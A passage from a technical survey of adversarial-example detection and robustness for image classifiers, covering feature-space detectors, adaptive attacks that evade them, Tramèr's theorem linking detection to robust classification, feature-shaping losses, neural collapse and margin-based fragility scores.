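| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Density at the last hidden layer | 3.81 | fails against an unaware attacker |

Density estimation forced the largest increase in distortion on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack already beat it without being adapted to it. Dropout uncertainty raised the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 more than sixfold. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, although a person still could not see the changes.

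In another test, the attacker knew less. The defender computed densities from 95% of the training images, and the attacker had only the other 5%. The attacker built a density estimate from that 5% and made adversarial images that evaded it. These images also evaded the real detector, with no extra distortion. Keeping the detector's data secret gave no protection, probably because any representative sample of clean images shows where their features are dense.

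### Near-perfect detection in medical images, and its reversal

Medical images produced some of the best detection results for the last hidden layer. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to make a yes-or-no diagnosis on each of three datasets: photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. PGD reduced the networks' accuracy from around 90% to below 0.5% by changing each pixel value by at most 1 of 255 steps.

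But the attacks were just as easy to detect. The density score had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all four attacks on all three datasets. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, had an AUROC of at least 0.986 when given the feature vector directly. Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks on medical images disturb wide areas outside the lesion, while the network's features for a clean image depend on a small region. An attacked image would then activate features that clean images do not.

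Detectors trained on one attack and tested on the other three had an AUROC of 1.00 every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the training and test attacks started from the same images, so the detectors had already trained on altered versions of the images used to test them. None of the attackers in the study took the detector into account.

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) did take detection into account. It used different collections of retina photographs and chest X-rays, and added brain scans. Its method gives an existing attack a second goal, which is to make the activations at every layer typical of clean images in the target class. The table compares ordinary PGD with the feature-hiding version, with perturbations limited to 1/256. The last two columns give the share of adversarial images that the detector catches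 at a 10% false positive rate.

| Images and score | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, hidden | Caught, ordinary | Caught, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, density | 0.994 | 0.734 | 98.6% | 13.2% |
| Retina, Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.042 | 100% | 0% |
| Retina, LID | 0.996 | 0.732 | 98.6% | 35.5% |
| X-ray, density | 1.000 | 0.823 | 100% | 50.5% |
| X-ray, Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% | 0% |
| X-ray, LID | 1.000 | 0.491 | 100% | 1.5% |
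| Brain, density | 1.000 | 0.615 | 100% | 23.1% |
| Brain, Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% | 0% |
| Brain, LID | 1.000 | 0.493 | 100% | 23.1% |

The density score uses only the last hidden layer, while the other two combine all layers. The attack still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of retina images, 90.9% of X-rays and all brain scans. When the density score was used on X-rays, about 0.909 × 0.495 = 45% of all attempts fooled the classifier and passed the detector, even though the detector also rejected a tenth of the clean images.

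Where the AUROC is close to 0, also rejecting unusually low scores would catch these images, but only until the attacker learned of the extra check. The detectors were trained only on ordinary attacks, so the results don't show how well they would do after retraining on images with hidden features.

The attacker in this test knew the classifier but not which detector was in use, so the figures may understate what a fully informed attacker could do. A detector can look robust simply because the test used an attack meant for another score. Yao and colleagues compared their own attack on retina images with one aimed at the density score. The density attack reduced the AUROC of the density score to 0.516, almost exactly chance, but left that of the Mahalanobis score at 0.865. Their own attack left density at 0.742 and reduced Mahalanobis to 0.064.

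They also explain why attacks on medical images are so conspicuous when nobody tries to hide them. With two classes, the gradient Wᵀ(p − y) introduced earlier becomes

(1 − p₁)(w₀ − w₁),

where w₀ and w₁ are the two rows of W, class 1 is the attacker's target and p₁ is its current probability. The gradient gets smaller as the attack succeeds, but its direction never changes. Every step tries to push the features the same way, so an attack that continues after the label has flipped can carry them far beyond the clean members of the target class. With ten classes, the direction can shift as the probabilities change.

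The formula doesn't show how far the features move. Yao and colleagues measured how much an attacker could change the activations within a fixed limit on pixel changes, and found that medical images allowed larger changes than natural ones. This would account for both results, because an attacker who can move the features easily can push them far from the clean data when ignoring detection and bring them close to it when trying to hide.

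On CIFAR-10, the attack evaded detection less completely. At a limit of 8/256, the density detector's AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.301, but the Mahalanobis detector's fell only from 0.914 to 0.827. The Mahalanobis distance may still be vulnerable on natural images, because this attack did not target it, and the direct attack by Vashagh and Razavi-Far defeated a score of this kind on the same dataset.

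### Unrecognisable images with normal features

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) reports an even more complete failure on CIFAR-10, but for an unusual kind of input. Borji reversed both parts of the usual definition by requiring the change to the image to be large instead of small and the classifier to keep its original, correct label. The resulting image looks like coloured noise to a person, but the classifier still labels it "dog" with almost complete confidence.

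Borji first generated the noise-like images without considering any detector. A Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 rejected all of them at a 5% false positive rate, along with 98% of ordinary PGD images. Two detectors that use only the classifier's output rejected none of the noise-like images, because the output was exactly what a clean dog picture would produce. The features contained information that the output lacked, which the null space argument suggests is possible.

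The attacker then added a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the classifier kept the correct label on at least 99% of the images. The images' mean L2 distance from the originals stayed at about 12. For comparison, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74 on images of this size. The attack also reduced detection to 0% for a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji had fitted to separate data, so the attacker did not need the exact means and covariance.

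Five volunteers looked at images of about this size from the version without the penalty and named the right class in only 9% of cases. This figure comes from just 23 judgements, but it is consistent with how other classifiers lost accuracy on the same images. An image can therefore have a normal feature vector without looking normal.

The attacker had a much larger pixel budget than in the other results here and did not have to move the features to another class, so these images are not adversarial inputs in the same sense. Pulling the features back towards their original class without changing the label is probably easier than hiding a wrong label within 8/255. The drop from 100% to 0% confirms that an attacker can remove the Mahalanobis signal, but it does not measure how easily an attacker can do so with small changes that flip the label.

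The advantage of the feature-based detector also depended on the network. With a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43–50% of the noise-like images, even when the attacker did not try to avoid it.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

These failures all concern particular scores, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to every detector, whatever it computes and whichever layers it uses.

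Together, the classifier and detector form a system that either labels an input or rejects it. This system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and if, for every image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects. By the theorem, if a system is robust at distance ε on some share of images, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

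Given an input x̂, the new classifier runs the original system. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x, on which the system is robust, to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

- If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
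- If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted image, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted image x′ that it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct too.

Suppose, for example, that an image is a single number, a clean dog has the value 0, and ε is 4. The system labels values between −1 and 1 "dog" and rejects all other values between −4 and 4. An attacker changes the value to 1.8, and the system rejects it. The classifier searches from −0.2 to 3.8, finds an accepted value such as 0.5, and returns "dog".

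Nobody could run this classifier on real images because the search is too large. A limit of 4/255 allows up to nine values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector has already used.

Suppose a system with a detector reaches 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 when it may reject inputs. By the theorem, there is then a classifier that reaches 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 without rejecting any. The best published figure that Tramèr could cite in 2022, for classifiers trained without extra data, was about 79%. The detector would therefore have implied an advance of about 11 points on a problem that many groups had worked on for years. A later comparison would need the best figure available at that time.

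Most papers on detectors report error rates instead of robust accuracy. Tramèr converts them with a cautious bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate) − (share of attacks missed) − (classifier's ordinary error rate).

A classifier with 95% accuracy, combined with a detector that rejects 5% of clean images and misses 10% of attacks within 8/255, would have a robust accuracy of at least 80%, slightly above the 2022 record at 4/255. Achieving these error rates against every possible attack within the limit would be remarkable, even though they would look modest in many detection papers.

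Tramèr applied the bound to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any existing one. The table shows the three detectors whose scores this report has described in most detail.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
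| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |

The comparison treats each paper's results as if they held for the worst attack within the limit, although most of the papers tested only a fixed list of attacks. It shows how much one would have to assume to rely on the measured error rates against an attacker who can choose any method. It doesn't contradict those rates for the attacks that the papers tested.

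The bound can also show that a test against an attacker who knows the detector used too weak an attack. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues was tested on MNIST against an attacker who knew about it and could change an image by up to 8.9 in L2 distance. It missed at most 5% of attacks at a 20% false positive rate. But the average MNIST digit is closer than 8.9 to some digit of another class, so an attacker could have substituted one digit for another. The attack in the test therefore cannot have been close to the best available.

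Under the theorem, a robust detector is consistent with what researchers know about practical classifiers only if very slow classifiers can be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr knows of no proof either way, but points to evidence that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. For example, adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images and still do much worse on new ones. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to attacks such as stickers, whose size people usually measure by the area they cover.

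The reverse also holds for the usual pixel distances. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. An option to reject could therefore double the perturbation limit at the same robust accuracy. Methods with provable guarantees come close to this. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one such detector had 37% at 8/255.

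### What a beatable detector is still worth

Defenders can argue that a beatable detector is still useful if it makes attacks harder. The density score did this on MNIST by forcing attackers to distort images more. If a person checks each image, making the change visible may stop the attack, but in an automated system the attacker only has to search longer. On medical images, Yao and colleagues hid the features without raising the pixel limit.

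Many attackers also lack full access. The attackers who had to build their own density estimate or face an unseen Mahalanobis detector did as well as those with full knowledge. Hiding the classifier was more effective than hiding the detector. On MNIST, attackers who had to practise on a substitute for an undefended network needed a mean distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for those with direct access. Adding a detector with an extra output class raised the 5.1 only to 5.3, so nearly all the protection came from hiding the classifier.

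Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on medical images, raising the pixel limit from 1/256 to 4/256. The attacker knew the type of network and had the same training data, but not the trained weights. On retina images with a ResNet-50, the hidden version fooled the classifier 68% of the time and reduced the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector to 0.091. On chest X-rays with the same type of network, it fooled the classifier 76% of the time, but the Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 0.859 and the density score kept 0.894. Withholding the weights can therefore preserve much of a detector's value, but an owner can't count on it. An attacker who can query the real system and see which inputs it rejects would know more than these attackers did.

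A third reply is that detection can be one defense among several. Combining scores helps against an attacker who knows about only one of them. For instance, the attack aimed at density on retina images left LID with an AUROC of 0.909. But the more general hiding attack weakened all the scores, and each added detector brings its own false alarms. Tramèr's theorem also applies to combinations, because several detectors that examine the same image amount to a single detector.

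It doesn't apply to measures outside the image, such as closing an account after a rejected upload. On chest X-rays, the density score caught about half of the hidden attacks at a 10% false positive rate. If each upload is an independent trial, an attacker has only a 3% chance of submitting five attacks without a rejection, but 41% of honest users would also have at least one of their first five uploads rejected. The owner would need a milder response, such as asking for a new scan, or a much lower false positive rate, at which the detector would catch fewer attacks.

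A detector's value also depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 attacks come from people running published code and 200 from people who have studied the detector. If the detector catches 90% of the first group's attacks and none of the second's, it stops 720. That may be worth having for a spam filter, where each blocked message reduces the harm. It is worth much less for a system where an attacker needs only one success, because all 200 informed attacks get through.

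## Training the network to make its last layer more informative

The detectors described above do not change how the network is trained. Someone who controls the training can also try to arrange the feature vectors so that attacks become easier to detect or harder to carry out, usually by changing the loss function.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. It constrains h(x) only loosely. It depends on the differences between logits, so the network can keep reducing it by making h(x) longer in the direction of its class, and any part of h(x) in the null space of W has no effect on it. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that the features of clean images therefore spread thinly over a large region. A detector then has to accept that whole region, which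 gives an attacker a large set of features to aim for.

### Making the wrong classes equally unlikely

An earlier proposal was the reverse cross-entropy of Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*. With C classes, the loss is

L(x, y) = −(1/(C − 1)) Σ log p_j, summed over every class j except y.

Minimizing this loss produces a backwards classifier, which gives the true class the lowest probability and the other classes equal probabilities. Flipping the sign of every logit after training replaces each probability with its reciprocal, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The network then makes ordinary predictions.

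Suppose that, after the flip, one network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.96 for dog, 0.039 for cat and 0.001 for car, and another gives 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Ordinary cross-entropy is about 0.04 for both. Reverse cross-entropy is 1.86 for the first and 0.70 for the second, close to its minimum of 0.69, so training with it favours the second.

With ten classes, requiring the nine wrong classes to have equal logits imposes eight equations. The probabilities depend on nine independent differences between logits, so one degree of freedom remains, which is how far the true class is ahead. Apart from variation in the null space, the clean features of each class therefore gather near a line. An attacker who follows the dog line out of the dog region reaches a point where all ten logits are equal and the network's confidence is only 10%, which is easy to notice. But only the final position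 of the features matters, so an attack can avoid this low confidence by ending in the middle of the car line.

Pang and colleagues tested the kernel density score as a detector on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, whose error rate was 7.0% with the new loss and 7.1% with the old one. The table gives AUROC values for attackers who didn't know about the detector. ILCM is a version of BIM aimed at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

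| Attack | Density, ordinary loss | Density, reverse loss | Confidence, ordinary loss | Confidence, reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.715 | 0.926 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ILCM | 0.842 | 0.939 | 0.164 | 0.641 |
| JSMA | 0.858 | 0.954 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.754 | 0.918 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

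The new loss improved density's performance most where it had been weakest. But against JSMA and the standard Carlini–Wagner attack, the classifier's own confidence did better than density with either loss. The reason to use density is that confidence fails completely against attacks that go far past the decision boundary.

Pang and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the density score. The attack is designed to give each adversarial image at least the median density of the training data. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded for nearly every image with the ordinary loss. With the reverse loss, it still succeeded for 88% of the images, but the typical change per pixel roughly tripled, from 1.26 to 3.89 of the 255 brightness steps. Pang and colleagues describe the resulting noise as visible, but 3.89 is less than half of the 8 steps that the usual L∞ limit allows for every pixel.

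On MNIST, 77% of the images fell below the median, and the typical change rose from 17 to 32 steps. That is a much better result, but a detector that rejected only 5% of clean images might still accept some of the images below the median.

### Pulling features towards fixed centres

Reverse cross-entropy still works through the logits. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, from the 2019 paper, acts on the features directly:

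L(x, y) = ½ ‖h(x) − μ_y‖².

Each class has one centre μ_c, which is chosen before training and stays fixed. All centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and the angles between them are as large as possible. For ten classes, the angle between any two centres is 96.4° (cosine −1/9), and the distance between them is √(2 × 10² × (1 + 1/9)) ≈ 14.9. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. The centres are fixed because, if they could move with the features, both could shrink to zero and the loss would vanish.

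A network with this loss classified 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.9% for cross-entropy. Under a 50-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy. Centres placed at random gave 18.4%, so most of the gain came from pulling each class together and the rest from spacing the centres evenly. Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to the new loss for these tests, also tried attacks that don't use gradients, and concluded that the robustness was real.

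Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the defense's accuracy to below 0.5% at almost the same perturbation limit. In the original evaluation, accuracy under a targeted PGD attack was 48.7% after 10 steps and 26.6% after 50. This heavy dependence on the number of attack steps might have been a warning.

Croce and Hein (2020) got the same result in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, using AutoAttack, which they had not adapted to this defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two of the attacks are forms of PGD, one of which follows the gradient of cross-entropy. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that several networks classified correctly, with a limit of 8/255. One of these networks was trained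 with another feature-shaping loss, which keeps the hidden features of different classes apart (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*).

| Training | Clean images | Cross-entropy PGD only | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 |
| Loss by Mustafa and colleagues | 89.2 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
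| Adversarial training with centre loss | 80.9 | 57.1 | 43.5 |

The fall from 89.5% to zero is a clear case of gradient masking, which the distances between class centres may explain. A feature vector at its own class centre is at a squared distance of about 222 from every other centre. If the class scores are negative squared distances, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of e⁻²²², or about 10⁻⁹⁶. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Adversarial images still exist, and attacks that use another objective find them.

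Combining the centre loss with adversarial training also brought no visible benefit. Robust accuracy was half a point lower than with adversarial training alone, and clean accuracy was six points lower. The networks may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the centre loss caused the drop. Researchers still use the idea. *3D-ANC* (2025), for instance, separates class centres by equal angles to make 3D point cloud recognition more robust.

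### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can produce much the same arrangement without a special loss. If training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, describe four parts of it:

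- Every feature vector in a class approaches the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1).
- Each row of the weight matrix W points in the same direction as the mean of its class.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

For ten classes, the angles are the same 96.4° as in the centre loss.

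Complete collapse would be very useful for detecting attacks. Relative to their overall mean, clean features would lie entirely within the nine dimensions that the class means span, so an attack that moved h(x) even slightly in any of the other 503 directions of a 512-dimensional feature space would be easy to detect.

Real networks fall short of this in two ways. First, many are not trained long enough to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) followed an image classifier on two datasets and a text classifier on two others, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. Second, even when the features of training images collapse, those of test images do not collapse in the same way. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier reports of this after training for 400 passes through the data.

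The second problem can ruin a Mahalanobis score. A covariance estimated from collapsed training features is close to zero in every direction, so ordinary new images seem very far from their class means. Setting the threshold on separate clean images, as recommended earlier, corrects the false positive rate, but the score still weights directions according to tiny variations among memorised images.

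### Whether tight clusters help

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the detector accepted the central attack because its squared distance from the mean of class B was 0.97. If training reduces the standard deviation of the class from 1 to 0.1, the same point has a squared distance of 97, and the detector rejects it. The radius of the accepted region shrinks from 2.45 to 0.245.

An attacker who knows this must choose the change to the image more precisely, but doesn't necessarily need a larger change. However tight the clusters are, the network still maps a dog picture to one centre and a car picture to another, so the features must cross the gap somewhere between the two pictures. If they cross close to the dog picture in pixel space, a small change to that picture is enough to move its features to the other side. The loss determines where the features of the training images end up,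 but does little to control how many pixels must change, or by how much, before the features cross.

Su and colleagues studied how attacks affect collapsed features. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, then attacked the training images with PGD at a limit of 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and when they grouped the attacked images by true class, the regular arrangement of the clusters had disappeared. Random noise of comparable size hardly disturbed the clusters.

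Much of it came back when Su and colleagues grouped the images by the class that the network now predicted. The mean of the images classified as cars pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of real cars. They call this "cluster leaping". This outcome is not obvious, since the attack only pushed the features away from the correct class, without targeting another one.

The match was incomplete because the means of the attacked groups had unequal lengths and the features within each group were more scattered than those of clean images. A score that compares only directions, such as the cosine version of the nearest-neighbour method, would have less information for detecting attacks than one that also measures length. Su and colleagues did not compute detection rates, and an average direction can match that of clean images even if many individual images deviate from it. The attacks were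 also not designed to match the clean features more closely.

One comparison suggests that collapse makes little difference in practice. Sun and colleagues tested their feature-path detector on a ResNet-20 with tight clusters in its last few layers and on a ResNet-18 with no marked clustering. The detector caught slightly more attacks on the ResNet-18. The networks differ in other ways, but if tight clusters helped much, the detector would probably have done better on the ResNet-20.

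### What adversarial training does to the features

At each step of adversarial training, the builder attacks the current network and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly, without prescribing how its features are arranged. The network can only succeed if its logits change little when the pixels change within the limit. Pang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 to measure the average L2 change needed to cause any wrong label. It was 0.07 for an ordinary network and 0.63 or more for adversarially trained ones.

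When Su and colleagues continued adversarial training until the network classified every attacked training image correctly, the features collapsed again. The class means for clean images coincided with those for attacked images, but the attacked features were more scattered around them. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly reports that clean features are more compact than adversarial ones.

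Adversarial training brings the features of attacked images closer to those of clean images of the same class, which reduces the difference that a detector's density or distance score measures. This hardly matters when the network labels the attacked image correctly. But a detector needs to catch the images that still fool the network, and the arrangement of the training features doesn't show where the features of those images lie. Su and colleagues found even less collapse on test images after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

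Collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Ordinary networks collapse but remain easy to fool, while TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produces robust networks without collapse. Its loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until both terms were close to zero. By their measure, the features stayed about ten times as spread out as after standard adversarial training, and the class means never became evenly spaced.

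Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that networks that resisted changes to the pixels were still highly vulnerable to small changes in their hidden activations. Attackers normally control only the pixels, so they can't exploit this weakness directly. But training against perturbed hidden activations as well as perturbed pixels made the whole network more robust. In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 49.1% accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the standard adversarially trained network in the table above.

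This fits the finding that retraining only the late layers doesn't make a network robust. Adversarial training can keep pixel changes from growing large before they reach the last layers, while leaving those layers as sensitive as before to the changes that do reach them.

### Margins that identify fragile inputs

The last layer may be better at indicating how easily someone could change an image's label by altering the image than at detecting whether someone has already altered it. An image is fragile if some perturbation within the limit ε would change its label, so even an unaltered image can be fragile.

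The exact measure of fragility is the input margin, the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the label. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and estimating it requires a new attack on every image. The logit margin is easier to compute because it is the highest logit minus the second highest. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* whether the logit margin can stand in for the input margin.

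The two are linked through the feature space. The distance from h(x) to the flat boundary between classes i and j is

(z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖,

where w_i and w_j are the corresponding rows of W. Suppose the logits are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 2.5 for car, and the row differences have lengths of 1 for dog and cat and 5 for dog and car. The cat boundary is 2 units away and the car boundary only 0.5, although cat has the second-highest logit. If all the row differences have the same length, as under neural collapse, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary.

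This still doesn't relate distances in feature space to distances in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if sorting images by logit margin and by input margin gives the same order. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates fragile images from robust ones.

They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the two margins' rankings of images matched in 32 adversarially trained networks. τ is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 19 networks had a τ between 0.68 and 0.82. A τ of 0.74 means that, for about 87% of pairs of images, both margins rank the same image as more fragile. On CIFAR-100, all 13 networks had a τ between 0.74 and 0.85.

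In the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, the logit margin identified images that were fragile at 8/255 with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. At a threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images, it also flagged 13% to 33% of the robust ones. The margin takes no extra computation, since the network already produces the logits.

The two exceptions, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, both came from training methods designed to enlarge the input margin. Perhaps pushing the boundary away from each image weakens the link between the margins, but the comparison can't establish the cause. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that margin-based training methods are complicated and that it is unclear which components produce the robustness.

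For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the input margin from the feature vector, using margins estimated by attacking 5,000 training images. The AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.885 for one network and from 0.833 to 0.937 for the other, so the features contained information about fragility that was not in the logit margin. Some of that information may have been in the other eight logits, which this experiment didn't test separately.

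The margin is much less useful for comparing networks. The strength of the link did not depend on robust accuracy, and one of the two exceptions was among the most robust networks in the study, with 63.9% robust accuracy. Also, doubling W and b doubles every logit margin without changing any label, so a network with larger margins is not necessarily harder to fool.

The method also does not work for networks without adversarial training, because almost every image is fragile in them and there are few robust ones to separate from the rest. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which uses margins to classify lung tumours from tissue slides, also notes that margins carry little information in such networks.

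A long training run might weaken the signal as well. If every feature vector were exactly at its class mean, all images in a class would have the same logit margin, and the margin couldn't be used to rank them. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that this collapse is never quite complete and that the remaining deviations from the mean carry the information.

Flagging fragile images is different from detecting attacks. One of the most robust networks in the study classified 92.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 67.7% under attack. About 24% of clean images were therefore correctly classified but fragile, which is far too many for most systems to reject. The score is better suited to deciding which images should get a slower check. An attacker can also aim for a large logit margin, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does when κ is high. Ngnawé and colleagues observed small margins on adversarial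 images, but those images came from a search for the nearest point across the boundary, where the margin is small by construction.

### From a margin to a guarantee

A margin can guarantee robustness to every sufficiently small attack if there is a known limit on how fast it can change as the image changes. Let m be the margin on a clean image, meaning the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Suppose that changing the image by a distance ε changes the margin by at most Lε, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Then no change smaller than m/L can alter the label.

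Suppose the detector rejects any input whose top logit leads by less than a threshold t. An attack of size ε can reduce the correct class's lead to m − Lε at worst, so a wrong class can lead by at most Lε − m. If Lε − m is below t, the detector rejects every input that the attack causes to be misclassified. With m = 3, L = 2 and t = 3, the clean image just passes, and every attack smaller than 3 either leaves the label unchanged or triggers a rejection. Without the detector, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for attacks smaller than 1.5.

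The option to reject doubles the distance, as in Tramèr's conversion of a robust classifier into a detector, but this detector is fast because it needs only the logits. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) develops this approach for existing classifiers and points out that any training method that enlarges the margins of clean images, including adversarial training, also improves the detection guarantee.

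Computing L exactly is intractable for large networks, and a cautious upper limit may be many times too high. If the builder in the example could only establish that L is at most 20, the guaranteed distance for the same image and threshold would be 0.3 instead of 3. Raising t doesn't help this image, because the detector would then reject its clean version. A useful guarantee therefore needs a network whose logits provably change slowly with the pixels, and tight clusters in the last layer do not provide that.

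## Adding a saturating function to the output layer

*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) proposed a defence that applies an activation function to the network's logits just before the softmax. The "activations" in the title are these functions, and the method does not read the feature vector h(x) or compute a suspicion score. It needs no new loss function and no adversarial images. The defence is meant to make gradient-based attacks fail, and nearly all of them did in the published tests.

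### Squashing the logits

The added function is either the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Both functions saturate, meaning they are almost flat when the input is far from zero.

During training, the network divides each logit by a temperature T (20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10) before applying the sigmoid, so it computes softmax(σ(z/T)). After training, the division is removed and the network computes softmax(σ(z)). The sigmoid's inputs are then 20 or 50 times as large as in training, so its outputs are almost exactly 0 or 1.

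This limits the probabilities. With ten classes, the best the sigmoid can do is to give the true class a value of 1 and the other nine a value of 0, so the highest possible probability is

e / (e + 9) = 0.232.

With tanh, the other nine classes get −1, and the limit is

e / (e + 9/e) ≈ 0.45.

The lowest possible probabilities are 0.085 and 0.061. Nearly every image gets the same top probability, so the classifier's confidence no longer shows which images are doubtful. A detector that uses confidence would have to compute it from the logits before the saturating function is applied.

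### Why targeted and untargeted gradients both vanish

In an ordinary network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k. Here y_k is 1 for the class that the attacker puts in the loss and 0 for the others. The sigmoid adds a factor to the chain rule. If s_k = σ(z_k), its derivative is s_k(1 − s_k), and the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) · s_k(1 − s_k) · ∇ₓz_k.

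With tanh, the middle factor is 1 − t_k², where t_k = tanh(z_k).

Suppose T is 50 and training has brought z/T to 3 for the true class. The factor s(1 − s) is then 0.045, which leaves a usable gradient. Without the division, the input to s is 150 and the factor is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. As with the centre loss, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number this small to zero. The factors for the wrong classes also round to zero if their logits are far enough below zero. If every term is zero, FGSM returns the original image.

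Defensive distillation, an older defence introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), also uses a temperature but masks only the untargeted gradient. The builder trains one network with a high softmax temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at a temperature of 1. Distillation makes the logits much larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an MNIST network's logits added up to 482 on average after distillation with T = 100, compared with 5.8 without it.

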